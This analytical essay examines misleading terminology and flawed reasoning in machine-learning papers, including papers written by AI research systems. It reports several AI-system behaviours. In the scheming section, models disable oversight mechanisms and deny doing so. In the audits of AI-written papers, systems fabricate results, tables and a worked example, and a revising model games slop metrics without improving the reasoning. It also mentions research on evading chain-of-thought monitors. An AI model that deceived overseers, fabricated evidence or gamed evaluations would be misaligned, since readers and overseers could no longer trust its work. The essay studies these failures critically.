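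Hermann and colleagues had a good reason to generate questions automatically. People had to write the questions for an earlier test, MCTest, and its 660 short stories with four questions each were too few to train a neural network, though over 50% of the questions required combining information from several sentences. The larger dataset was valuable for training, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but it could not support a claim about comprehension in general.

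Later benchmarks with similar names led to bolder claims. Mitchell quotes the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading", which appeared after programs outscored people on such a test. The people were typically Mechanical Turk workers, and many of the tests let programs succeed through statistical shortcuts. Lipton and Steinhardt make a related complaint about a 2017 paper that claimed "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer". The program had a low error rate on test images drawn from the same source as its training images, whereas dermatologists must handle unfamiliar and changing circumstances. The comparison may be accurate for those images, but "dermatologist-level" suggests that the program matches dermatologists across their whole job.

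### Technical terms with a second meaning

Even a specialist can misread an overloaded term, because both of its meanings are technical.

"Deconvolution" is a simple example. A convolution slides a short list of weights along some data and takes a weighted sum at each position. With the weights ½ and ½, it replaces neighbouring numbers by their average, so the input (4, 2, 6) becomes (3, 4). Deconvolution, in its original sense, means recovering the input from the output. Two averages are not enough to determine three numbers, but if we also know the first was 4, the others must be 2 and 6.

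Deep learning researchers often use the same word for a transposed convolution, which spreads each number out according to the weights and adds up the overlaps:

$$(3, 4) \;\rightarrow\; (1.5,\; 1.5 + 2,\; 2) = (1.5,\; 3.5,\; 2)$$

A transposed convolution restores the original number of values but not the values themselves. It is useful in networks that build a large image from a small grid, where training chooses the weights and nothing needs to be undone. According to Lipton and Steinhardt, the word "deconvolution" entered deep learning through a paper that did address deconvolution, and later authors extended it to any network with this kind of layer. One paper they cite uses the phrase "upconvolution (deconvolution)". The confusion is usually harmless to someone building an image generator, but someone trying to sharpen a blurred photograph could easily choose the wrong operation.

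"Generative model" has changed more gradually. Traditionally it meant a model of $p(x)$, the probability of each possible input, or of $p(x, y)$, the probability of each input together with its label. A discriminative model covers only $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label once the input is known. Suppose a spam filter looks only at whether an email contains the word "prize":

| | Spam | Not spam |
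|---|---|---|
| Contains "prize" | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Does not contain it | 0.05 | 0.75 |

A generative model in the old sense contains all four numbers. We can calculate from them that 20% of emails contain "prize" and that 75% of those are spam. A discriminative model gives only the probability that an email is spam, which is 75% if it contains "prize" and about 6% if it does not, so we cannot use it to calculate how common the word is.

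Researchers now use "generative" for almost any model with realistic output. The word used to mean a model of the data's probability distribution, so readers might expect a GAN to be able to complete the right half of a given photograph from the left half. GANs produce convincing images but have no direct way to do this. One paper that Lipton and Steinhardt recommend therefore separates "prescribed" models, which specify probabilities, from "implicit" ones, which only provide a way to draw samples. This distinction makes it defensible to call a GAN generative, but the word is harder to defend for a model that only predicts an output from an input, even if the output is a sentence. Lipton concedes that he used the word this way in a 2015 paper. Large language models fit the old definition, since multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a whole text.

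"Covariate shift" has a precise meaning that tells researchers what they can do about it. The distribution of inputs changes between training and use, but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{new}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose 10% of young patients and 40% of old ones have a disease. The overall rate will be 16% at a clinic where 80% of patients are young, and 34% at a second clinic where 80% are old. A researcher who has disease data only from the first clinic, but knows the ages at the second, can calculate the second rate by counting each young patient as a quarter of a person and each old patient as four. This works under covariate shift, where the mix of ages differs between the clinics but the disease rate at each age does not. If 30% of young patients at the second clinic have the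 disease, the shift is no longer covariate shift, and the calculation still gives 34% when the true rate is 38%.

Covariate shift requires that the right output for a given input stay the same, but Ioffe and Szegedy left out this condition when they borrowed the term for "internal covariate shift". When a network's earlier layers change, the right output for a given input to a later layer usually changes too, so methods that rely on the condition do not carry over. Lipton and Steinhardt report that by 2018 Ioffe and Szegedy's batch normalization paper was the first result on Google Scholar for "covariate shift", so a student who searched for the term would have learned the looser meaning first.

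### Interpretability, generalization and fairness

The two meanings of "deconvolution" are easy to state. Suitcase words are harder to sort out because people may not notice that they are using the same word for different things. "Interpretability" can refer to a model simple enough for a doctor to follow step by step, or to a picture showing which pixels influenced a complicated model's answer. A hospital could have either without the other. Two papers that both claim to improve interpretability may therefore appear to disagree when they have different aims.

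"Generalization" means, in its exact sense, doing well on test examples drawn from the same source as the training examples. People also use it for doing well on a different population or outside the laboratory. If a program that reads medical scans scores 95% on new patients at the hospital that supplied its training data and 70% at another hospital, it has generalized well only in the first sense. A paper that reports only the first figure is accurate, but a reader who takes the word in its wider sense will overestimate the program.

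A suitcase word remains imprecise even when it is quantified. Lipton and Steinhardt criticize an equation in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that relates "intelligence" to "optimization power". The equation treats each as a single number, which would first require showing that one number can capture everything readers associate with the word. This is close to mathiness, since the exact symbols are only loosely connected to the words they represent.

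Fairness researchers have borrowed legal terms such as "disparate impact," which in American employment law is a doctrine about practices that look neutral but fall more heavily on a protected group. In machine learning, it often means a simple comparison of rates. If a program selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.6. In court, such a gap can begin a case but does not decide it, because the employer may show that the practice is necessary for the job. Adjusting a program to bring the ratio to 1 does not necessarily make it lawful. Lipton and Steinhardt worry that policymakers will conclude that ethical aims are easy to build into software. They give no evidence about what policymakers believe, but they are right that the legal doctrine differs from the machine learning measure.

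### When suggestive names are defensible

Lipton and Steinhardt do not want to ban suggestive names. They accept that a properly qualified comparison with human thought can point to a useful source of ideas, and that a broad term like "artificial intelligence" can suit a university department. They also recognise that a ban can come too late, because once a term has a technical meaning, later authors confuse some readers whether they use it or replace it.

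New methods sometimes need new words. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post on McDermott's idea, quotes Philip Agre, an AI researcher who became a critic of the field. Agre observed that when a researcher introduces a new method and a new way of talking about it, existing methods can pull the new one back towards traditional mechanisms and language. Requiring sober, established names could therefore hide a real innovation. This is a good reason to allow new vocabulary, but not to choose words that imply a human ability.

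Another defence is that mental words are only shorthand. Mitchell discusses this defence using the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its lead researcher said that late in one match it "thought it would win". AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning from each position, so the phrase could have meant only that this estimate had become high. An IBM executive's claim that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds is harder to restate literally. If "read" means "process", a hospital that wants to know what Watson learned from the texts can infer little from the claim.

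Mitchell replies that shorthand can mislead the public and unconsciously affect how experts think about their own systems. The headlines she cites support the first point, since journalists repeated benchmark names as descriptions of abilities. Her evidence for the second is weaker, because the remarks she quotes show how experts talked but not what they believed. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises a more balanced version of her view. She regards thinking by analogy as natural and central to intelligence, but warns that calling text extraction "reading" can lead people to overestimate what a program does.

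"Attention" shows when the defence works. Minsky included it among his suitcase words, but in Chen and colleagues' network it has an exact definition. The network scores each word of the story against the question, turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, and averages the numerical representations $p_i$ of the words:

$$o = \sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i$$

If we replace "attention" with "weighted average" throughout the paper, its results are just as convincing. The name may also help readers remember what the weights are for. But someone who cites a large weight on a word as proof that the network based its answer on that word is relying on the everyday meaning of "attention", and has to test the claim separately. Replacing "reading comprehension" with a neutral term would make the results less convincing, because only the everyday meaning makes a high score sound like progress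 towards understanding language.

The defence that words change their meaning works only when the old meaning has fallen out of use or the context makes clear which one applies. "Deconvolution" is tolerable in a paper that defines the layer. "Covariate shift" is worse, because researchers still rely on the old meaning when they choose a correction. Authors can keep a settled name and state its meaning in one sentence, which takes much less work than renaming it across the literature. Lipton and Steinhardt also suggest that surveys of a field could replace human-sounding names with sober ones, so that individual papers don't have to.

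### "Scheming" and "reasoning" in language models

The dispute over mental vocabulary has become more serious now that language models write fluent prose and act on computers. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticized research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what a system's developers or users want, and compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied heavily on anecdotes, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. A striking transcript from a language model can be as ambiguous as the famous case of Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed for the water and then for the bird.

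Researchers who study scheming can reply that the word refers to behaviour they can observe. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues placed models in situations where deceptive actions would help them achieve a goal. Some models tried to disable a mechanism for overseeing them, and some later denied what they had done. Such behaviour could do harm whatever is happening inside the model. But in the main experiments the researchers supplied the goal and told the model to follow it strongly. The results therefore support the word "capable" in the title, but they don't show whether models develop such goals on their own and hide them. Testing that would require experiments that vary the instructions and compare the results with those of ordinary mistakes.

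Many language models produce a long text before their final answer, and developers call this text "reasoning" or "thinking". In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) argue that these human terms give users unjustified confidence in the answers and encourage researchers to treat the text as an account of how the model reached them. They prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens".

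Their evidence includes experiments in which the same research group trained small models to solve mazes. The training examples contained the steps of a standard search algorithm, so the researchers could check each step the models produced. Models often found a correct path after invalid steps. Models trained on steps taken from unrelated mazes did about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. If the steps had worked as reasoning about the maze, replacing them with irrelevant ones should have hurt performance more. The evidence is strong for these small models, but large models trained on ordinary language may use intermediate text differently.

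*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes text that rationalizes an answer the model could have reached without it from text that carries out part of the computation. In its experiments, models given tasks hard enough to require intermediate steps revealed more of those steps, and a second system could monitor them. The paper is about safety monitoring, but its distinction suggests a narrower use of "reasoning", since the word may fit one transcript and not another from the same model. Researchers can investigate which kind of text a transcript contains by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes as the new step implies it should.

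## The four patterns in papers written by AI systems

Language models now write whole machine learning papers, usually after running the experiments themselves. Experts who examined individual AI-generated papers have found three of Lipton and Steinhardt's four patterns: speculation presented as explanation, gains without an identified source, and misleading terms. The main audits of 2025 and 2026 report no clear case of the fourth, mathiness, though there are reasons to expect it. None of these audits counted the patterns, so the evidence doesn't show how often they occur.

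### Fabrication and error

AI-generated papers also have faults that are not on Lipton and Steinhardt's list, including fabrication (reporting results or facts that no experiment produced) and mistakes in code, data or arithmetic. The four patterns can occur even when every number in a paper is correct, so counting invented results does not measure them.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, mostly found fabrication and error. They tested the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released in 2024. It proposes ideas, edits and runs code, writes a paper and then reviews it. The system needs a working program to start from, so Beel and colleagues gave it a simple film recommender and asked for ways to make recommenders use less energy. Five of the twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. Several manuscripts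 contained invented numbers, and the structural faults included leftover placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here".

One of their examples is closer to Lipton and Steinhardt's concerns. A paper reported better accuracy from an experiment that was meant to save energy but used more computation. The measurements may have been right, but like a spurious theorem, they did not support the paper's intended claim.

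*MLR-Bench* (2025) tested six language models and a coding agent on research tasks drawn from a set of 201 from machine learning workshops. It reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. This is a strong reason to check the numbers in such papers, but it does not measure how often their explanations go beyond the evidence.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) lists four failures of AI research systems: badly chosen benchmarks, leakage of test data into training, misused metrics, and post-hoc selection (choosing what to report after seeing the results). Unlike leakage, which is an error, post-hoc selection is closer to an unexplained gain, because it can make luck look like progress. Suppose a system trains 20 equally good versions of a method, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The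 best version will score about 1.9 points above the true average. If the paper compares it with a single run of the baseline, most readers will credit the method with a gain that came from selection.

Asking an AI system for better evidence can lead it to fabricate some. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system whose early instructions told it always to include ablation studies. When it had not run any, it sometimes invented a whole table of results. The developers fixed this by telling it to include only results it had observed.

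### "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising"

The AI Scientist's developers analysed in detail one paper that the system wrote in 2024 using the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. The example is dated, but the developers' comments are unusually specific.

"Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising" is about diffusion models, which generate data by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time. During training, a program adds random noise to real examples, and a network called the denoiser learns to predict that noise. The paper's data were points on a plane that formed simple shapes, such as two crescents ("moons") or a dinosaur.

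The AI Scientist proposed splitting the denoiser into a "global" branch for the overall shape and a "local" branch for fine detail. If $x$ is a noisy point and $t$ is the stage of noise removal, the new denoiser computes

$$w(t)\,G(x,t) + \big(1-w(t)\big)\,L(Ax+b,\,t)$$

where $G$ is the global branch and $L$ the local one. Training sets the weight $w$, which can change from stage to stage, and also the numbers $A$ and $b$, which belong to an "upscaling" layer placed before the local branch.

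The paper scored its models by estimating the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generated points are from the true distribution and is zero when the two match. For example, if half of the true points fall in each of two regions but the model puts 60% in one and 40% in the other, the divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.02$$

On the dinosaur, the new design lowered the estimate by 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862. The developers found that the paper's main results matched the experiment logs.

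They were less convinced by the paper's explanation, and wrote that "the reasons for its success may not be as explained in the paper". The upscaling layer turned the point's two coordinates into four numbers, but the local branch used only two of them, which were in effect mixtures of the original coordinates. Nothing in this step singles out fine detail, and if training left the coordinates unchanged, both branches would receive the same input.

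The developers thought the network resembled a mixture of experts, a design in which several subnetworks share the work and a learned rule sets how much each contributes. The weight $w$ changed during noise removal, which suggested to them that "something non-trivial" was happening. They accepted that the branches might have specialised in global and local features, but said this claim needed more rigorous investigation. Their comparison to a mixture of experts was also untested, though they presented it as an interpretation. The AI Scientist's paper has the same fault as the 2015 explanation of batch normalization. Both attribute a real gain to a plausible mechanism that nobody had tested.

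*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) repeats the criticism of the upscaling layer but prints a different version of the code, in which the local branch uses all 256 of the layer's outputs. Each output is still a weighted sum of the same two coordinates plus a constant, so the doubt about the explanation remains.

The paper also failed to identify the source of its gain. The local branch alone had the same layers as the entire original denoiser, so the new network was larger, and a larger network may do better however its parts are arranged. It would have helped to test a single-branch network of the same size and a network whose two branches received identical input. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer, a language model that scores papers by a conference's guidelines, listed "insufficient ablation studies" among the paper's weaknesses and recommended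 rejection.

The name "local" is a wishful mnemonic in McDermott's sense. If the branch were called G0034, the only evidence that it handled fine detail would be the changing weight. That change shows that the network used the branches differently at different stages, but not what either branch learned.

The paper also contains errors and fabrications. On the moons dataset, the divergence rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which is worse, but the paper called this a "3.3% improvement". It also named the wrong graphics processor, though the system had no way of knowing which one was used. Readers can catch the false "improvement" by comparing two numbers, but they need to know how diffusion models work to doubt the paper's explanation. The developers wrote that their automated reviewer only partly identified the paper's real shortcomings. They compared the AI Scientist to an early-stage researcher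 who can carry out an idea but may not fully understand why it works.

### Gains and names in the system's other papers

The developers found similar faults in other papers the system wrote. "StyleFusion" added a "style adapter" to a small language model and reported strong results. The developers thought the method might work just because the adapter added parameters. They also noticed that the program seemed to assign the style labels at random at every training step, which the paper did not mention. If so, the labels contained no information about style, and nothing the network learned from them justified the word "style" in the method's name.

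Another of the papers used an overloaded term. It studied grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new examples jumps long after the network has fit its training data. The paper linked this to "minimal description length", a term from information theory for the fewest bits that can describe a model together with the data. It measured description length by counting the parameters above a threshold. But two networks with the same count can need very different numbers of bits, such as when one repeats a single value many times. The developers found that the count correlated with grokking, but they wanted other estimates and basic ablations. They also found that the system had invented one of the plots.

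The developers observed these faults directly and could inspect the code as well as the papers. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of their own system, which makes their criticisms more credible. But they chose which papers to discuss, so their examples cannot show how common the faults were. They also described a more general problem. The system ran few experiments per idea and had difficulty controlling for the number of parameters or the amount of computation in its comparisons, which they wrote "often leads to deceptive or inaccurate conclusions".

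### A paper that passed workshop review

A later version of the AI Scientist writes its own starting code, tries many variants of an experiment and runs ablations in a separate stage. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. People chose the three from a larger set of outputs but did not edit them. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which were high enough for the workshop, where 70% of submissions were accepted. The team then withdrew it, as planned.

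That paper tested whether a penalty could help a recurrent network handle new combinations of familiar parts, in this case arithmetic expressions. The penalty discouraged large differences between the embeddings (numerical representations) of successive symbols. It did not help, and the paper reported this as a negative result. When Yamada and colleagues reviewed the paper by the standards of a main conference, they found no adequate explanation of why the penalty should have helped. The workshop reviewers also asked for a better justification.

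The paper confused the embeddings with the hidden state, which is the network's running memory of the sequence. Yamada and colleagues warned that readers might think the penalty applied to the hidden state, and the reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made that mistake when summarising it. The fault is close to overloading a term, since the paper blurred two terms that each have a precise meaning.

An error in the code, which reviewers could not have seen in the text, put about 57% of the test examples in the training set as well. A network that had memorised all of those and answered only half of the rest correctly would score about 78%, so the reported accuracies are a poor measure of how well the network handles new expressions.

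Yamada and colleagues also report that the AI Scientist's papers score higher with an automated reviewer as the underlying language models get newer. Since an earlier reviewer caught only some of the problems in the dual-scale paper, higher scores are weak evidence that the explanations have improved.

### Two papers judged by experts on the same question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents with stricter reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

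One question concerned the personas that language models display and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed since training. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the tables paper scored 1, and the reviewers rejected both. Some of their objections resemble Lipton and Steinhardt's patterns:

| Reviewer's objection | Paper | Closest pattern |
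|---|---|---|
| A few failed signals do not show that no signal inside the model could work | Tables | Speculation worded as a finding |
| The measure of a trait is weak and may be circular | Personas | Misuse of language, if the measure does not capture what its name implies |
| The traits look hand-picked and the choices post hoc | Personas | None |
| The work adds little to earlier papers | Tables | None |
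| The writing hides what matters or what was done | Both | None |

The objection about failed signals is the best match. After several failed attempts to build a detector, the agent argued that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Lipton and Steinhardt mostly discuss guesses about why a method works. This was a guess that a whole class of methods could not work, but the paper also presented it as a finding.

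The match with misuse of language is less certain. In its own final review of the personas paper, the agent asked how a fixed list of words could measure verbosity rather than topic. If the list measured topic, the count was accurate but "verbosity" was a misleading name for it.

The agents' response to criticism shows why caveats alone do not fix speculation. Other AI systems repeatedly reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the experts made later. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found it so "heavily hedged" that it was often unclear what the agent had done. Putting the speculation under a separate heading, like the dropout paper's "Motivation", would have been clearer.

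The personas agent did better at finding the source of a gain. After a poor AI review, it trained a rival method with the same budget as its own, and the result overturned its main claim. The agent reported this even though it made the paper less attractive. Melis and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for language models.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. They found five cases in which subordinate agents invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft. This is much better than the 80% that *MLR-Bench* reported, though it comes from only two projects.

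Both papers reported negative results, as the workshop paper had. With no gain to explain, they could not credit one to the wrong component. They therefore provide little evidence about whether newer systems would explain a success more carefully than the AI Scientist did in 2024.

The study has other limits, most of which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. However, a repeat of the tables project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced many of the same failures, so the results do not depend on one model or one set of tools. Kirgis and colleagues plan further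 tests with newer models.

### Mathiness is expected but not documented

None of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues list concerns an irrelevant theorem. In the dual-scale paper, the developers specifically praised the mathematics for describing the algorithm in the code precisely. The paper on description length comes closest to mathiness among these cases because it attached a formal term to a crude count, but the developers do not describe any theorem or derivation in it.

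This absence is weak evidence that AI systems avoid mathiness, because the projects offered few opportunities for it. The AI Scientist's starting programs were small experiments, and both of Kirgis and colleagues' questions came from empirical papers.

The fault can be expected in other AI-generated papers for two reasons. Language models learn to write from human papers, including those with decorative mathematics. Automated reviewers may also encourage it, as Lipton's colleague said human reviewers did. The reviewer of the dual-scale paper complained of a lack of "detailed theoretical justification", while the developers wanted to know whether the two branches did what the paper claimed. A theorem about two-branch networks might have satisfied the reviewer without showing whether the branches worked as claimed.

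Someone could collect AI-generated papers that contain theorems and check whether each paper's main claim would be weaker if its theorem were false. The main claim of the Adam paper was no weaker when its theorem turned out to be false.

### Six measures of "scientific slop"

Oh and colleagues worked on a much larger scale but measured different faults. They define scientific slop as recurring breaks in the reasoning that connects the parts of a paper. Their 390 AI-generated papers consist of 143 by FARS, a system that runs experiments and writes them up, and all 247 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers written mainly by AI. They paired each with a human-written paper, usually on the same research problem and with the same kind of contribution.

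Most of the measures give the share of a paper's parts that have a particular fault. If a paper has 20 labelled items, such as sections, figures and tables, and 12 of them are never referred to in another section, it scores 0.6 on cross-section references. Accuracy in the table below gives the share of pairs in which the AI paper had the worse score, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 50%.

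| Measure | What counts as a fault | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | A section, figure or table that no other section mentions | 90.5% |
| Figure exposition | Material in the method diagram that is not needed to show the method | 80.9% |
| Citation isolation | A sentence that cites one work without relating it to another | 79.3% |
| Evidence gap | A table of results but no concrete example anywhere | 76.4% |
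| Macro redundancy | A sentence that largely copies an earlier section | 72.3% |
| Argument graph | A key claim that comes before the context supporting it | 58.6% |
| All six combined | | 85.9% |

The best text-based detector tested, Binoculars, identified the AI paper in 68.7% of pairs. It measures how predictable the wording is to language models, so it doesn't account for how the sections of a paper fit together. The combined score is wrong less than half as often.

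The combined score's advantage over Binoculars is smaller in a more practical test. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human papers, the combined score detects 27% of the AI papers and Binoculars detects 24%. Cross-section references alone detect 65%, so combining them with the other measures made the result worse. The argument graph, which comes closest to measuring the order of an argument, was only slightly better than guessing.

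A paper could score perfectly on all six measures and still have any of Lipton and Steinhardt's four patterns. For example, it could credit its gain to the wrong component. The evidence gap is the only measure that draws on their argument and the one closest to the patterns, but a missing example does not mean that the paper's explanation is wrong.

The choice of papers also affects what the 85.9% means. Leading venues had accepted all the human papers, whereas Agents4Science had rejected 199 of its 247 submissions. The comparison therefore does not separate the difference between AI and human authors from the difference between ordinary papers and accepted ones.

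The measures track quality among human papers too, so a bad score is a sign of a weak paper in general. Oh and colleagues applied them to 1,177 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. In every year, including those before language models could write a paper, rejected papers tended to score worse than accepted ones.

But quality probably does not explain the whole difference. Oh and colleagues converted the scores into a probability of AI authorship, using the FARS papers and their human counterparts. The average was 26% for ICLR papers that reviewers had rated 2 and 12% for those rated 9. So even the weakest human papers looked, on average, more like the accepted human papers than like the AI ones. A direct test would pair AI papers with rejected human papers on the same problems.

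The way the papers were processed may also have affected the most accurate measure. Oh and colleagues read the human papers from their source files but had to reconstruct 229 of the Agents4Science papers from PDFs. They checked the method on 18 papers available in both forms and found a median of 20 section headings instead of 21. That check does not show whether the reconstruction missed cross-references, which would make the AI papers look worse than they are. The matching was also looser for some subjects, and only 196 of the 247 Agents4Science papers had a counterpart on the same research problem.

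### Better scores without better reasoning

Oh and colleagues then asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to revise the AI-generated papers in three rounds. They compared several kinds of instruction by measuring how far the revised papers were from the human averages, added up over the six measures:

| Revision | Distance from human averages |
|---|---|
| None | 1.78 |
| General request to improve the paper | 1.68 |
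| Response to an automated review | 1.48 |
| General request, using the Claude Code editing tool | 1.40 |
| List of the detected slop, with advice on fixing it | 2.31 |
| The same kind of list, with every change checked against the study's records | 0.52 |

Telling the model about the slop lowered the scores on three measures, where lower is better, to far below the human averages. Two of the model's edits improved the scores without improving the reasoning. In one conclusion, it added references to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which pointed readers to evidence without connecting it to a claim. In another passage, it removed a repeated sentence together with four citations that the paper needed.

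The method with checks, which Oh and colleagues call SciSlopHarness, uses a separate model to compare each change with the original paper, the experiment results and the code, and reverses any change they do not support. In the conclusion with the scattered references, it instead added a single reference to a table that supported the claim. When Oh and colleagues removed the checking step, 23% of rounds broke a rule such as preserving every reported number and citation, compared with none under the full method. This is good evidence that the checks prevent damage. But the distance in the table still depends on the six measures, so it cannot show that the papers' conclusions became more reliable.

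One paper reported only overall results and gave no concrete example. Despite instructions not to invent one, the model added a worked example about a falling rubber ball, with questions, answers and numbers that appeared nowhere in the study's records. The paper's evidence-gap score fell from 1 to 0, the best possible. With the checks in place, the revised paper instead said that it had no individual cases to show, and scored 0.5.

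## What changes when papers are cheap to produce

When Oh and colleagues gave a language model a list of faults to fix in a paper, some of its edits improved the scores without improving the reasoning. The same could happen on a much larger scale if developers train AI systems on published papers or reward them for reviewers' scores. The systems would learn whatever gets a paper accepted, which may include the four patterns.

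### Imitation and reward

This argument combines claims from different people. Lipton and Steinhardt say that reviewers place a high value on technical novelty and tend to take equations as a sign of depth. They also explain that Steinhardt presented speculation as explanation because he wanted to share intuitions that mattered to the work but weren't fully worked out, and was reluctant to label a core part of his argument as speculative. The paper didn't include his doubts, so a model trained on it gets only the confident sentence.

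The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman describes the same gap in his own field. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) writes that language models learn from texts that record ideas after someone has put them into words and leave out the thinking that came before.

The claim about reward resembles a worry about using AI for safety research, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed in his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* If people cannot evaluate such research well, AI systems may produce work that looks better than it is. The danger is greatest for conceptual work, which is hard to test by experiment.

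It is an inference from these claims that automated research would reproduce the four patterns. A simple model shows how it could happen even if reviewers mostly reward quality. Suppose a paper's score is its real quality $Q$ plus a bonus $D$ for features that only look like quality, and a system writes many drafts and submits the one with the highest score. If $Q$ and $D$ are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_D$, then

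$$\text{share of the gain that comes from } D = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_D^2}$$

The share is half if $D$ and $Q$ vary equally, and four-fifths if $D$ varies twice as much as $Q$. A machine can add a theorem in seconds, but a better experiment takes computing time, so $D$ could easily vary more than $Q$ among the machine's drafts.

The argument fails if reviewers don't reward the patterns. Eriksson's raters with scientific degrees gave no extra credit for an irrelevant formula, and the experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected both AI-generated papers. But hiring experts to score thousands of drafts is too expensive, so developers are more likely to use automated reviewers, and the automated review of the dual-scale paper included a request for more theory.

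In 2018 Lipton and Steinhardt asked whether open review, where anyone can read the reviews, reduces these problems or makes them worse. It could make them worse, for example, by giving developers thousands of scored papers to train models on.

### What each pattern costs to produce and to detect

The AI Scientist (2024) estimates that its system produces a paper for about $15. If three reviewers spend three hours each on a paper, the review takes nine hours of expert time, however little the paper cost to write. How much of that time a machine could save depends on the fault the reviewers are looking for.

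Unexplained gains are the problem most likely to improve. Finding out what produced a gain takes many training runs and someone to organise them, so it is easier to leave the ablation out. An AI agent can do the organising, and can run more thorough ablations than most people would. Removing one component at a time from a method with three components takes four runs, but misses cases where two components do the same job. Testing every combination takes $2^3 = 8$ runs, or 40 with five random seeds each, which is little work for an agent if the network is small.

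Large models would still be expensive to test, because the agent saves labour, not computing time. Testing every combination of ten components would take 1,024 runs. Authors would still have a reason to hide ablations that make their method look less original, so reviewers would have to ask for them.

Machines can help with mathiness by making proofs much easier to check, but they do little to establish whether a proof matters. In a proof checker such as Lean, an author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step. Lean would have rejected the faulty replacement in Kingma and Ba's proof. The rule for getting from $d \le D^2$ to $\Gamma d \le \Gamma D^2$ also requires a proof of $0 \le \Gamma$, which is false for Adam in general.

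A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the prose. If machines make it easy to attach a verified theorem to any paper, people who use mathematics as decoration will no longer risk a refutation. Reviewers may even be more impressed by a verified theorem than by an ordinary one, and Romer's market for lemons could then fill with true but decorative theorems.

Speculation takes only a sentence to write, but the 2015 explanation of batch normalization stood for three years before Santurkar and colleagues tested it by adding noise. An agent could run that experiment quickly today, but only after someone had decided what the explanation meant and what would count against it. Automated scorers such as James and colleagues' can flag claims that are stronger than their evidence. However, authors can satisfy a scorer by adding "may" everywhere, and heavy hedging made one of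 Kirgis and colleagues' papers hard to follow.

Inventing a misleading name also takes no effort. A program could do the renaming in McDermott's test, but a reader would still have to judge whether the argument is convincing.

### The papers SSRN removed

SSRN is a site where researchers post papers before peer review. As of 26 August 2026, Nicholas Polson, an established statistician at the University of Chicago's business school, had 258 working papers, according to the economist Jeremy Horpedahl's *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)* (2026) in Economist Writing Every Day. Li and An (2026) report in *1个月写104篇论文，这位终身教授的产出速度吓到同行* that 104 of them were from August alone, or four a day. The next day, *The incredible shrinking SSRN page* (2026) recorded his list falling from 259 papers to 99, then 44, then 1, before the page disappeared.

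SSRN removed 257 papers and froze the accounts that had uploaded them, according to Infobae's *Un profesor publicó más de 200 textos académicos en nueve meses* (2026), which cites *The Washington Post*. Welborn (2026), in *Publisher Removes 200 papers University of Chicago Statistician Wrote*, puts the number at 253. An SSRN spokesperson said the main problem was the unusual pattern of submissions rather than a lack of disclosures about AI. Polson said he had used AI to speed up routine work on problems that interested him, and blamed the criticism on jealousy and a wish to appropriate his process.

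The case shows that a researcher with AI tools can post papers much faster than others can assess them. It shows little about the papers' quality, because SSRN acted on the pattern of submissions, and removing a preprint doesn't mean it is wrong. Horpedahl thought any single paper read like normal academic work. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, disagreed after opening an 80-page paper on human connection. That paper includes a "Master Equation", which sounds like mathiness, but Gelman chose it because it looked interesting and hadn't read the others.

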